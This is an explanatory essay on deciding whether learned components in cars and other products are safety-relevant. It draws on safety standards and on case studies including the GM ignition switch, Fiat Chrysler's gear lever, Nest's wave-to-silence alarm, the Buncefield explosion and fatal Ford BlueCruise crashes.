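# Deciding whether a learned component is safety-relevant when its failures cannot all be foreseen

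## What does it mean for a learned component to be safety-relevant?

A part of a car, medical device or industrial robot is safety-relevant if it can contribute to injury or death through what it does or fails to do. Industry standards use "safety-related" and "safety-critical" for nearly the same idea. Only some parts can cause such harm, and engineers try to identify them early because strict design rules, extra testing and outside oversight are expensive, and no manufacturer applies them to every part.

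Deciding which parts of a product are safety-relevant has become harder now that products include learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules engineers wrote. Examples include a camera system that recognises pedestrians and a feature that adapts to a driver's habits. Engineers usually assess a conventional part by asking how it can fail and tracing the consequences. They often cannot do this completely for a learned component, because a harmful behaviour may appear only for certain inputs or only when the component interacts with other parts or with people.

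### Hazards, failures and functions that fall short

In safety engineering, harm usually means physical injury or damage to health. NASA's *Software Assurance and Software Safety Standard* (2022) defines a hazard as a state or set of conditions, inside or outside a system, with the potential to cause harm. A car travelling too close to the one in front is in a hazardous state, even if no collision follows. Risk is the probability of harm combined with its severity.

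*RL-STPA* (2026), a paper on analysing learned control systems, repeats the criteria of the safety researchers Nancy Leveson and John Thomas: a hazard is a condition of the whole system, not a defect in a component, and it leads to a loss in some worst-case environment. "The car is too close" is therefore a hazard. "The radar is broken" is a possible cause of that hazard, and people often confuse the two. The distinction matters because the car can end up too close even when the radar works.

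The usual definition of failure, as given by the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf, is narrower than the everyday one. A system fails when it can no longer perform a required function, or cannot perform it within specified limits. Hardware often fails at random, for instance through radiation damage, but Khlaaf (2023) stresses in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that software does not. Software failures are systematic, which means they come from the design and only a change to the design removes them. She also insists that a system can do harm while meeting its specification, so evidence that a product does what its makers intended is not yet evidence that it is safe.

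A safety function is meant to prevent or reduce harm. The usual example comes from the International Electrotechnical Commission's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2005), an introduction to its general standard in this field. A machine has a rotating blade under a hinged cover. Lifting the cover cuts power to the motor and applies a brake. A hazard analysis might show that the brake has to act before the cover has risen 5 mm, and that the blade has to stop within one second. Those requirements describe the safety function. Engineers then decide how dependable it must be, based on how bad the injury could be and how often someone lifts the cover.

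A product can be dangerous even when nothing in it fails. For road vehicles, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) addressed this in a separate standard, ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). Its central term is functional insufficiency, which means a gap in the specification, or a limit on what the technology can do, that contributes to hazardous behaviour when some condition on the road triggers it. In one of the standard's examples, an adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, follows too closely because its specification is incomplete. In another, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes on a highway. The older standard, ISO 26262, deals with electronic faults, and engineers who apply it assume the intended function is safe and look for departures from it. ISO presents the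 two standards as complementary and singles out machine learning as a technology for which insufficiencies matter.

### What the label decides

Under ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), engineers rate each hazard and give the function a grade, which determines which of the standard's requirements and safety measures apply. The four automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) run from ASIL A to ASIL D, the most stringent. Below ASIL A is QM, which means that ordinary quality management is enough. Under the standard's vocabulary, QM is not an ASIL. ISO is revising this vocabulary, and a new edition was at the working-draft stage in March 2026, according to ISS, the Serbian standards institute.

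If a project has safety-critical software, NASA requires its manager to implement a further set of safety requirements. For projects that have none, an older edition of NASA's engineering handbook contains the instruction "If no safety-critical software is found, stop."

This makes the two possible mistakes unequal. Treating a harmless component as safety-relevant wastes money and the time of safety engineers, who are scarce, but treating a dangerous one as irrelevant to safety means it never gets the analysis that might have exposed the mistake. Classification can also be circular. NASA classifies software as safety-critical only when engineers can trace the label back to a hazard analysis. This sensible rule guards against arbitrary labels, but it works only if somebody has already thought of the hazard.

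### Purpose and consequence

Engineers use two tests to decide whether a component is safety-relevant. Under the purpose test, it qualifies if it exists to prevent harm. The IEC takes this approach, using "safety-related" for systems that must perform some function to keep risk at an accepted level. Under the consequence test, a component qualifies if its failure could cause harm, whatever its purpose.

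Suppose the machine with the blade gains a feature that sets the blade's speed to suit the material. The feature doesn't protect anyone, so it is not safety-relevant under the purpose test. But it is safety-relevant under the consequence test, because if it sets the speed too high, the brake may need more than a second to stop the blade, and the operator's hand may reach it while it is still spinning.

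A defender of the purpose test can fairly reply that in IEC's procedure the hazard analysis comes first and covers the whole machine in its environment. A competent analyst should therefore notice the overspeeding blade and add a speed limiter. The limiter would then be safety-related, and the speed feature would not need to be. The test works well if the analyst notices the hazard but is weak otherwise, because nobody has a reason to examine a feature that wasn't built for protection.

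NASA accepts either test. Its current criteria cover software that causes or contributes to a hazardous condition, as well as software that controls or mitigates one. An older NASA checklist also covered some software that merely shares a processor with safety-critical software. Legislators must also decide which tests to use when they define a "safety component", as the EU has in its AI Act.

### Two meanings of "convenience"

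When a manufacturer or regulator calls a feature a convenience, they may mean that it brings no safety benefit or that it can do no harm. Evidence for one of these claims does not support the other.

Whether a component improves safety is easily confused with whether it can cause harm. David Harkey, president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, described partial driving automation as "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats" (IIHS, 2024). This automation steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver must keep watching the road. The comparison suggests that it is harmless, but the research behind the statement examined only whether it improves safety.

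Jessica Cicchino of the institute compared police-reported crash rates for BMW and Nissan cars in 17 US states between 2013 and 2022, and found no clear evidence of a safety benefit from partial automation. Nissan Rogues with partial automation had 62% fewer front-to-rear crashes than Rogues with no crash avoidance features. Rogues with collision warning, automatic emergency braking and adaptive cruise control, but without the full system, had 54% fewer. The apparent extra gain from the automation was just as large on slow roads, where the system does little. The differences between the cars were also greatest in the dark, and Rogues with the system were more likely to have good headlights. Cicchino could not tell whether the system was switched on in any given crash, and newer systems may perform better.

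This doesn't show whether the feature can hurt people, because a crash rate is a net figure. If steady following distances prevent some crashes while bored drivers cause others, the rate can stay flat even though the feature contributes to injuries. IIHS warned in the same announcement that partial automation can create a false sense of security and cause drivers to stop paying attention. Cicchino called safeguards against this essential, which is consistent with her view that partial automation is not a safety feature.

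However, a component meant to prevent crashes does not necessarily prevent them. Lane departure prevention easily passes the purpose test because it exists to avoid crashes, but in the same data on the Rogues, it had no significant effect on the crashes it was meant to prevent.

### How learned components differ from written software

Ordinary software is already hard to analyse. IEC concedes that the complexity of electronic systems makes it impossible in practice to determine every failure mode or test all possible behaviour. Still, programmers normally start from a written specification and can check the program against it.

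The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that a learned component's specification is its set of training examples. This specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect an example for every possible camera image paired with every possible laser scan. Between the examples, engineers rely on an assumption of smoothness, which is that an input between two training examples should produce a response between their two correct answers. This is hard to ensure for some learning algorithms.

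If a failure is a departure from specified limits, and the training data are the only specification, then a component that reproduces a bad pattern in its data has not failed. An engineer searching for failures may therefore miss the problem.

The errors are also unevenly spread, because training algorithms usually minimise the average error over all the examples, which favours common situations over rare ones. Suppose that one input in a thousand is both unusual and dangerous. A component that gets all of those wrong and the rest right is still 99.9% accurate, so its average accuracy is almost useless for judging how it handles dangerous cases. This problem gets worse when the mix of situations changes after release. The National Academies mention medical imaging systems that developers train on patients of a university hospital and then install in hospitals with very different patients.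 Cases that were rare in training may be common there, which raises the error rate.

Developers can respond by setting a separate accuracy target for each scenario, with stricter targets where mistakes would do more damage. The committee recommends moving toward such targets, which should help with the listed scenarios. For inputs unlike anything in the training data, however, the committee says developers have to assume that their data vary in all the ways that matter, and that they cannot check this assumption before the product is in use.

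### Two kinds of emergent failure

Emergent failure is harmful behaviour that nobody designed or listed. Some of it arises entirely within the learned function. For example, the National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that used snow in the background as evidence for a bear. No engineer had written a rule about snow; the system learned the shortcut because it worked on the training pictures. Engineers can look for such shortcuts by changing a picture's background and checking whether the answer changes.

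That search would not help with emergent failures, which arise between parts, or between parts and people, when each works as intended. ISO gives the example of a parking brake activating during automated driving, which is hazardous even if the brake engages on command and the driving function keeps the car moving, as each should. Another of its examples is mode confusion, in which the driver believes a function is on when it is off. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) adds that harm can build up from issues that different people each considered minor in their own component. The paper draws on System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method whose developers treat safety as a property of the whole system.

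Both can contribute to the same accident. In a scenario from ISO, a highway assistant steers wrongly under one condition, a camera meant to detect driver inattention fails to do so under another, and the driver is not looking. Harm occurs only when all three happen at once, so an analyst who studies the steering alone could judge its error tolerable, assuming the driver will correct it.

A failure described as "emergent" may still be foreseeable. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) argue in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* that what developers call unintended consequences are often just consequences nobody tried to anticipate. To demonstrate this, they used a language model to help them analyse a seemingly harmless app, a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. They identified 20 stakeholder groups, 145 possible losses and 1,159 hazards, and merged the hazards into 50. One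 was that the app might recommend trails during hazardous conditions, which they believe they would have missed without a systematic search.

The totals deserve some caution because the list also includes the lack of a central dashboard for monitoring performance, which is a missing part and not a dangerous state in Leveson and Thomas's sense. The number of entries also doesn't show how good the list is, and Hong and colleagues leave it to human developers to judge which entries matter. Even so, the hazardous trails are a valuable finding in a product that few people would have thought to examine.

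### The speed chooser

We can compare the methods of hazard analysis using a hypothetical product called the speed chooser, a learned component in an ordinary passenger car. When the driver switches on cruise control, the speed chooser sets the cruising speed based on the driver's habits, and the cruise control holds that speed. The driver still steers, and can brake or pick another speed at any time.

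The manufacturer sells the speed chooser as a comfort feature, and it has no protective function. Although no engineer specified or asked for this, it has learned to hold a high speed through roadworks because drivers in its training data usually did.

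## How have features treated as conveniences contributed to harm?

Long before learned components were common, engineers misjudged which parts of a product could hurt people. Investigators have traced several of these mistakes from the design decision to the injury or recall. Four of them involve a car's ignition switch, an electronic gear lever, a smoke alarm that people could silence by waving, and a fuel gauge at an oil depot.

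### The General Motors ignition switch

The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small General Motors (GM) cars turned too easily to reliably hold the key where the driver put it. A knee brushing the key fob could turn the switch from "Run" to "Accessory" while the car was moving. The engine then stalled, and the driver lost power steering and power brakes.

GM hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why it took so long to recall the cars. He told a Senate subcommittee that a single engineer had approved the switch although it was far below GM's specification (*Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*, 2014). GM engineers knew about the stalls from the start of production but did not consider them a safety issue. They reasoned that a driver could still wrestle a stalled car to the side of the road, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began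 GM recall woes* (2014). Valukas's report to GM's board said that GM treated the stalls as a "customer convenience" issue, "something annoying but not particularly problematic" (quoted in Jalopnik's *GM's Scathing Internal Inquiry Is A Tale Of Bureaucratic Incompetence*).

The engineers had overlooked the airbags. GM had designed them not to deploy when the ignition was off, to avoid injuring people in parked cars. This was a sensible safety measure, but it depended on the car being stationary whenever the key was out of "Run". When the key slipped at speed, the driver lost the airbags along with power steering and power brakes.

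The convenience label delayed a recall in several ways, most directly by making cost a consideration. According to the Valukas report, as quoted in CNNMoney's *GM deleted references to engines stalling*, GM employees received two conflicting messages, "when safety is at issue, cost is irrelevant" and "cost is everything". Because the problem was labeled a matter of convenience, the second message applied. Engineers debated in committees whether any fix was cost-effective, and Valukas attributes this focus on cost to their failure to understand that the defect affected safety.

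GM rejected a change to the head of the key that would have significantly reduced the shutoffs for less than a dollar a car, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York (*Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors*). The company later recalled about 2.6 million cars (Fortune, 2015), so changing the key on all of them would have cost less than $2.6 million. By the end of 2015, it had spent over $2 billion on the defect.

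Treating stalls as a convenience issue also kept GM from considering evidence that might have changed that classification. According to Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect*, quality manager Joseph Taylor and others saw moving stalls this way, and he did not report the ones he and his staff experienced. In 2005 a GM engineer hit the key with his knee on a test drive and the engine cut out, but GM categorised his report as an annoyance. According to GM's own chronology, published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2014), GM took no action on an October 2004 report that the key might turn during driving, on the grounds that the part met requirements, though by Valukas's account it did not.

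Some employees objected. In October 2005, one was driving a Chevrolet Impala home when she hit a pothole and the car shut off at 45 miles per hour. She wrote to colleagues that this was "a serious safety problem" and that she was "thinking big recall". GM recalled that model in June 2014, two days before the hearing transcribed in House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2016). Valukas testified there that until about 2009 GM staff "looked at this as a convenience matter".

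Keith Young, a Wisconsin state trooper, was the first person to connect the ignition switch to the airbags. He was investigating a 2006 Cobalt crash that killed two teenage girls, and he found the switch in "Accessory" and the airbags undeployed. He then looked up complaints to the federal regulator and a bulletin GM had sent to its dealers, and concluded that the switch had disabled the airbags. GM had a copy of his report in its files in 2007, but no engineer investigating the switch reported seeing it until 2014. Young made the connection without knowing more about the car than GM's engineers, because he worked backwards from the airbags' failure to inflate. The engineers had started from the stall and considered how much it would annoy drivers.

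Misclassification explains only part of the delay, because GM concealed the defect for the last 20 months. Some GM staff knew by the spring of 2012 that the switch could disable airbags, but the company did not tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, until February 2014. GM admitted this and forfeited $900 million.

The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a US consumer group, disputes the explanation for the earlier years too. In a letter to Valukas, it argued that GM did not need to discover the airbag connection because a stall on the road was already a recognised safety defect. Federal courts had treated it as one since the 1970s, whatever manufacturers called it. In May 2004 GM itself had approved a safety recall of two sport utility models because they could stall.

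GM approved that recall only after a long dispute with NHTSA, so the recall doesn't prove that the Cobalt's engineers thought stalls were dangerous, but it does show that the company had a recent precedent. GM's choice of words also supports the group's argument. According to *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014), GM warned dealers of a potential "stall" in February 2005, but product investigators deleted the word before GM issued a fuller bulletin late that year. The manager who drafted the bulletin explained that "stall" was a "hot" word that might raise a safety concern and suggest a recall. Some people at GM evidently knew that others would see a stall as a safety problem.

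The number of deaths is uncertain. GM at first acknowledged 13, and later 15. Its compensation fund, whose final report Autoblog (2015) reproduces, accepted 124 of 473 death claims, along with 275 injury claims. The fund did not investigate whether the switch had caused each death, in order to pay claimants quickly. It also disregarded driver negligence, although 92 of the 124 files contained clear evidence of it, such as speeding or not wearing a seat belt. The switch could still have contributed to those deaths by disabling the airbags. The figure of 124 is best read as the number of death claims the fund considered good enough to pay.

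An engineer could have found the hidden connection by listing every function that depends on the key's position and checking what each one does if the key moves while the car is at speed. GM had a committee for this kind of question. Valukas explains that it included engineers from across the vehicle's systems because they were supposed to recognise whether a problem affected other functions. The committee had the right specialists, but when it saw a presentation of two "best solutions" in March 2005, it was discussing how to fix an annoyance, and neither solution improved the switch.

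### Fiat Chrysler's gear lever

Fiat Chrysler's electronic gear lever contributed to injuries even though, unlike GM's substandard switch, it worked as designed. A conventional automatic lever stays in the position the driver selects, so the driver can see or feel that the car is in Park. Fiat Chrysler's lever looked conventional but sprang back to the same central position after every shift, so the driver had to read a display on the knob or the dashboard to find out which gear the car was in.

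Some drivers got out thinking the car was in Park when it was not, and it rolled away. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2016), which closed the agency's investigation EA16-002, lists 266 crashes and 68 injuries. The US recall covered about 811,600 vehicles: Dodge Chargers and Chrysler 300s from model years 2012 to 2014, and Jeep Grand Cherokees from 2014 and 2015.

NHTSA's table lists no deaths, but the agency separately mentions a fatal incident involving a 2015 Grand Cherokee in Studio City, California, on the weekend of 18–19 June 2016, which it says "may be related" to the defect. Fiat Chrysler had announced the recall in April, before its software remedy was ready. In May it sent owners a letter telling them to check the display and apply the parking brake. It began notifying Grand Cherokee owners of the remedy on 24 June, a few days after the death.

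A safety feature contributed to some of these accidents. To stop cars from rolling away with the engine off, Fiat Chrysler had programmed the engine to keep running if the driver pressed the stop button in any gear but Park. The sound was supposed to remind the driver to shift, but the engine was so quiet at idle that many drivers did not notice it. Some got out of a running car that they thought they had parked and switched off.

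NHTSA does not say how Fiat Chrysler classified the gear lever. Selecting Park is obviously a matter of safety, but the feel of a lever is easier to mistake for a matter of taste. The company received negative feedback soon after the cars went on sale. It returned to a lever that stays in position for the 2015 Charger and 300 and the 2016 Grand Cherokee, but did not recall the older cars until NHTSA was investigating. This looks like a response to an unpopular design rather than a safety defect, although Fiat Chrysler may also have believed that the existing chimes and warning messages were enough.

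Engineers probably would have found the problem, which a search for broken parts would have missed, if they had watched ordinary drivers park and get out and compared how often they made mistakes with this lever and with a conventional one. NHTSA cites field data showing that drivers of these cars made more errors when shifting to Park. It also found that the lever appeared to violate several basic guidelines for vehicle controls from a 1995 report for the Federal Highway Administration. Two of them are that controls should work the way people expect and that the operations with the greatest effect on safety should be the easiest to perform. A reviewer could have checked the design against those guidelines on paper.

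Fiat Chrysler's remedy, "Auto Park", works even if the driver notices nothing. For example, the car shifts itself into Park if it is almost stationary, the driver's belt is unbuckled, the door is ajar and nobody is pressing the brake. Since this was a software update, the cars must already have had the necessary sensors. Engineers could have included the function from the start if they had defined the hazard as a driver getting out of a car that can still move. If they had asked only whether the lever selects Park on request, they would have found no problem.

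### Nest's wave-to-silence alarm

Nest Labs began selling the Nest Protect, a combined smoke and carbon monoxide alarm, in November 2013. Its "Nest Wave" feature let people temporarily silence some alerts, or cancel a test, by vigorously waving an arm near the unit. The alarms shipped with the feature switched on, according to the US Consumer Product Safety Commission's recall notice, *Nest Labs Recalls to Repair Nest Protect Smoke CO Alarms* (2014).

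In laboratory tests, Nest found "a unique combination of circumstances" that made it question whether people could activate the feature by accident and delay the alarm in a real fire, according to the company announcement quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Nest Labs Suspends Sale of Smoke and Carbon Monoxide Detector*. Nest stopped selling the alarm in April 2014 and turned off the feature in existing units. A recall of about 440,000 units followed in May. Nest had received no reports of incidents, injuries or property damage.

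Nest Wave was meant to spare people annoyance, so it would not be safety-relevant under the purpose test. But it works only by keeping an alarm quiet, and if it does this at the wrong moment, it defeats the purpose of the product. It arguably still helps safety indirectly, because people who can easily quiet a false alarm have less reason to take the alarm down.

Nest Wave is the closest of these four cases to a learned component, because it had to interpret what people were doing. As with learned components, its average accuracy would be a poor guide to its safety, because fires are rare and people move differently during them, for instance by flapping at the smoke.

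An engineer would catch this problem by listing everything that can silence or delay the alarm, then asking when each could happen by mistake and whether a fire makes that mistake more likely. Nest's laboratory tests did expose the problem, but only after the alarm had been on sale for several months.

The feature had been switched on by default. Nest expected to need two to three months to get approval to restore it, according to a letter by its chief executive that The Next Web's *Nest halts sales of the Nest Protect alarm* (2014) summarised.

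### The tank gauge at Buncefield

Early on 11 December 2005, petrol overflowed from a tank at the Buncefield oil storage depot in Hemel Hempstead, England, and the vapour exploded. The tank had an automatic gauge, mainly a tool for running the depot, which showed the fuel level on a screen so that control room staff could manage filling. The dedicated protection against overfilling was a separate high-level switch, which was supposed to shut the valves automatically if the tank became too full.

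COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, a report by the British regulators of major accident hazards, describes the accident. At 3:05 a.m. the gauge stuck, so the level on the screen stopped rising while the tank continued to fill. The gauge's three alarms didn't sound because they relied on the same false reading. The high-level switch didn't work either, and by 5:37 petrol was spilling from the roof. More than 250,000 litres had escaped by 6:01, when somebody pressed the fire alarm button. This started a firewater pump, which probably ignited the vapour. The explosion injured over 40 people, and the fire lasted five days. Nobody died, partly because the neighbouring industrial estate was quiet early on a Sunday.

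In practice the gauge had become the main protection against overfilling, because supervisors filled tanks until an alarm sounded. They depended on it more as the depot grew busier. Fuel throughput had increased fourfold since the late 1960s, partly because a neighbouring Shell terminal closed in 2002. With less spare room in the tanks, supervisors sometimes let the level rise past even the gauge's highest alarm. They also could not directly see the flow in two of the three pipelines. Shortly before the explosion, the flow in one of these rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without their knowledge.

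The evidence that the gauge was treated as a convenience comes from how the site handled it, rather than from a formal label. The gauge had stuck 14 times in just over three months. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle, and they did not always log the fault. The operations manager did not know how often it stuck. Nobody had carried out a risk assessment of control room operations. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, lists the depot's use of operational control systems for safety-relevant alarms among the causes.

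Supervisors noticed that the gauge was unreliable. They brought in a small alarm clock, which they sometimes used as a reminder that a tank was nearly full, and one of them asked for a back-up high-level switch. They did not know that the existing switch was missing a safety-critical padlock, which it needed to hold its test lever in the working position. The contractor's staff had left the padlock off because they apparently thought it was only there to prevent tampering.

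An analyst could have found the weakness by tracing the information from the tank to the valve. DNV GL (2016), a risk consultancy, drew the gauge, the supervisor and the valve as a single loop in its analysis of the accident. The supervisor relies on the gauge to know when to stop the flow, and a stuck gauge looks the same as a tank that has stopped filling. Later versions of the gauging system could raise an alarm when the level didn't match the filling data. Process Engineering's *Lessons from Buncefield* reports that the official investigators went further and recommended independent, automatic protection that doesn't need an operator to respond.

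An analysis from the 1960s might still have missed the problem, because the depot then handled a quarter as much fuel. Somebody would have had to repeat the analysis as the depot's work changed.

### Four patterns of misclassification

These cases are well known because they ended in deaths, an explosion or a large recall, so they illustrate how misclassification happens but can't be used to estimate how often it does. Many other features have presumably been treated as conveniences and never hurt anyone. It is also easier to identify the right analysis after an accident than before it.

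In the GM case, the airbags had a hidden dependency on the key's position, which the people responsible for the switch did not know about. Nest Wave could inhibit a safety function. GM's switch could too, but Nest's engineers had built that ability in on purpose. Engineers can look for both hidden dependencies and the ability to inhibit safety functions before a product goes on sale, because the connections are in the design.

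Fiat Chrysler's gear lever misled drivers. The drawings would show how the lever moves but not what a driver believes after using it, so engineers need to test it with people. The same is true of driving automation such as Ford's BlueCruise and Tesla's Smart Summon. At Buncefield, people came to rely on a feature as they used it. This pattern is the hardest to detect in advance because the reliance may not exist when the product is new, and the people who rely on a part may never tell those who classified it.

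The speed chooser cannot switch off a protective function, but the other three patterns could all apply to it. The engineers who designed the cruise control may have assumed that a person would choose the speed and check that it suited the road. The speed chooser breaks that assumption, as GM's loose switch broke the assumption behind the airbag rule. A driver might also believe that the car has detected the roadworks when it is only repeating learned behaviour. After months of sensible speeds, the driver may stop checking, and the manufacturer could not have observed this before the car went on sale.

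## What happened when driving automation was sold as a convenience?

BlueCruise, Ford's partial driving automation system, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on most North American motorways as long as they keep watching the road. In early 2024, two drivers using it hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph, and three people died. Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB Holding Hearing on Two Fatal Ford Hands-Free Crashes*, quotes Ford calling BlueCruise "a convenience feature designed in accordance with industry standards for partial autonomy".

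The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found no mechanical defect in either Ford (*Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode*, 2026). Both drivers had stopped paying attention, and the cars behaved much as Ford had designed them to.

### The crashes in San Antonio and Philadelphia

The first crash happened at 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas. A Ford Mustang Mach-E travelling at 74.7 mph in a 70 mph zone hit a Honda CR-V that had stopped in the centre lane, and the Honda's driver died. The road was straight, dry and lit, and the Honda was in clear view for about 12 seconds before the impact. The driver of a car ahead of the Ford had changed lanes in time to avoid the Honda.

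The Ford's driver, a 44-year-old man, showed no signs of intoxication. He was following directions to a charging station on the car's central screen. The car had warned him to look at the road 29 seconds before the crash and again at 8 seconds. "I saw a black thing, and that's about all," he told police. The NTSB could not determine why the Honda had stopped, but its driver's blood alcohol level was nearly four times the Texas legal limit.

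The second crash came eight days later, at 3:16 a.m. on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, where roadworks had reduced the speed limit from 55 to 45 mph. Another Mach-E, travelling at 72.4 mph, hit a Hyundai Elantra. The Elantra's driver had stopped in the left lane behind a broken-down Toyota Prius to help. He was getting out of his car, and the Prius driver was standing beside it, when the crash killed both men.

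The Ford's driver, a 23-year-old woman, had been drinking. The NTSB estimates that her blood alcohol level was between 0.14 and 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice Pennsylvania's limit of 0.08, and a blood test also found cannabis. A camera image from two seconds before the crash shows her holding what looks like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. At her speed, she could have seen the Elantra for about five seconds at most, compared with nearly eight seconds at 45 mph. She may have had less time, because another car had just swerved around the stopped vehicles and might have blocked her view of them.

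Neither driver braked or steered away, and neither car did so for them.

The NTSB names the drivers' conduct first in both statements of probable cause. In San Antonio, it blames the driver's failure to respond on distraction caused by overreliance on the automation. The car's inability to detect and respond to the Honda contributed, as did the Honda's position in the road. In Philadelphia, it blames alcohol, distraction, and overreliance on and misuse of the automation. It lists the driver's speed as a contributing factor, along with Ford's failure to integrate its speed-limiting function properly with BlueCruise.

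### How the design left everything to the driver

BlueCruise combines lane keeping with adaptive cruise control. Above 65 mph, Ford's cruise control does not slow down for a stationary vehicle, even if the sensors have detected it. A vehicle counts as stationary only if the sensors have never registered it as moving, so the rule does not cover a car they have tracked braking to a stop. NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025) puts the threshold at 62 mph, but both cars were going faster than 65 mph.

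Ford chose this rule to avoid false braking. At long range, the sensors are more likely to mistake a sign or a bridge support for a stopped vehicle, and a car that brakes suddenly for no reason endangers the traffic behind it. But the rule also meant that the driver or another system had to respond to real stationary vehicles. The owner's manual warned that the cruise control was not a collision avoidance system, but it didn't mention that above a certain speed the car would ignore stationary vehicles.

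Automatic emergency braking is a separate system and has no such cut-off. According to the manual, it can respond to vehicles at any speed the car can reach, although darkness may limit its performance. But it brakes only when the camera and radar together indicate a hazard with high confidence. In Philadelphia, the combined data registered the stopped Elantra only 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of 0 on a scale where braking requires 5. The car requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, too late to help.

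Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems of this type to reach the confidence needed to brake for a stationary vehicle in such conditions. The Mach-E had performed well in emergency braking tests, but the tests with a stopped vehicle went up to only 25 mph in the United States and about 50 mph in Europe. The results therefore didn't show what the car would do at 70 mph in the dark.

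Drivers can also switch emergency braking off until they next start the car, and BlueCruise will still work. Both drivers had left it on, so this option played no part in the crashes. The NTSB still criticised the option because it removes a layer of protection when the driver may be paying less attention.

Another Ford function, Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control, could have reduced the speed in Philadelphia. It adjusts the cruising speed to the limit, which it gets from road signs and a digital map. Drivers did not have to use it with BlueCruise, and those who did could set it to allow up to 20 mph over the limit. In a 45 mph zone, that setting would still have permitted 65 mph.

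Ford's cars do not record whether the function is on. The NTSB infers that it was off in Philadelphia, because the car was going faster than 65 mph, the most the function would have allowed if the camera had read the temporary signs. The NTSB assumes that the camera did read them, since they were clearly visible. If the camera had missed them, the function would have relied on the old 55 mph limit still in the map and allowed 75 mph, so the driver could have been going 72 mph with it on.

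The NTSB concluded from existing tests that the warning and braking systems would have been more likely to help at 45 mph. The speed chooser could create the same hazard by holding a high speed through roadworks. A comfort feature that only chooses a speed can therefore determine whether the car's emergency braking has a realistic chance of working.

The cruise control ignored stationary vehicles and the emergency braking was unlikely to react, so safety on a dark motorway depended on the driver. Ford had installed a camera on the steering column to make sure drivers paid attention. If a driver looks away from the road for five continuous seconds, the car warns them. If the driver still doesn't look up, the warnings become more urgent, and eventually the car slows down or stops.

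Looking at the road for only 0.2 seconds resets the five-second timer. The NTSB reconstructed where the San Antonio driver looked in the last five seconds:

| Where he looked | For how long |
|---|---|
| Central screen | 1.4 seconds |
| Road | 0.4 seconds |
| Central screen | 1.6 seconds |
| Road | 0.4 seconds |
| Central screen | 1.0 second |
| Road | 0.2 seconds |

He looked at the screen for four of the five seconds, and the monitoring system classified him as attentive throughout. None of his glances exceeded two seconds, the longest that NHTSA's design guidelines for in-car devices recommend. An engineer who checked each glance separately would have found nothing wrong, because the danger came from the glances taken together.

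The Philadelphia driver probably got around the monitor by holding her phone in her line of sight to the road. The system recorded with high confidence that she was looking through the windscreen throughout the last five seconds. Investigators tested this by putting another person in the same position in a Mach-E, with a phone at the top of the steering wheel. When he looked at the phone, the system consistently recorded him as looking at the windscreen. The camera faces the driver from the steering column, so it cannot see an object between the top of the wheel and the windscreen.

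Stricter monitoring is possible. To get a top rating from Euro NCAP, the European car safety programme, a car must warn drivers when they look away for three seconds, or when their shorter glances add up to 10 seconds within a 30-second period. Only a two-second look at the road resets the count. The NTSB estimates that the San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of his last 30 seconds. A monitor that met these criteria might have given him an extra warning, though the data have gaps in which he could have looked at the road long enough to reset the count.

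Ford was not unusually careless with BlueCruise. It restricted hands-free driving to mapped motorways and tracked drivers' eyes, while some competitors only checked for pressure on the steering wheel. IIHS and the magazine Consumer Reports rated BlueCruise favourably compared with other manufacturers' systems.

### Harm without a broken part

Inspecting these cars for a broken part would not have revealed the problem. The cruise control ignored stationary vehicles at high speed, as Ford intended. The emergency braking did not act on a detection below its confidence threshold, and the monitor reset its timer after a short glance. ISO calls these functional insufficiencies, and a particular combination of speed, darkness and inattention turned them into a hazard.

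The evidence for this is stronger for the Philadelphia crash than for the San Antonio one. The NTSB ruled out mechanical defects in both cars, but the module that should have stored the San Antonio car's sensor data recorded nothing, so that car may have had an undetected electronic fault. The crash can be explained without one, because even a car in perfect condition would not have been expected to stop.

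The same conditions weaken the cruise control, the emergency braking and the driver, so they are not three independent layers of protection. High speed disables the cruise control's response to a stationary vehicle and makes detection harder for the emergency braking. A quiet road at night gives the driver little reason to expect a stopped car, and the automation works well enough there for people to stop watching. If an engineer estimated that each layer would miss a stationary vehicle one time in a hundred, multiplying the figures to get one in a million would understate the risk.

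A defender of Ford could reply that the drivers caused these crashes, because Ford told them to watch the road and they did not. This argument has some force, especially in Philadelphia, where a driver that drunk might have crashed without any automation. The NTSB itself stresses that impaired drivers are dangerous with or without automation.

But under the consequence test, a component that contributes to harm is safety-relevant even if it isn't chiefly to blame. The San Antonio crash is the clearer case because the driver was apparently sober and knew the car well. In the half minute before the crash, he twice looked away for at least five seconds. Few people would do that at 75 mph while steering by hand, because the car would soon start to drift out of its lane. BlueCruise kept the car in its lane, which removed the most immediate reason to look up.

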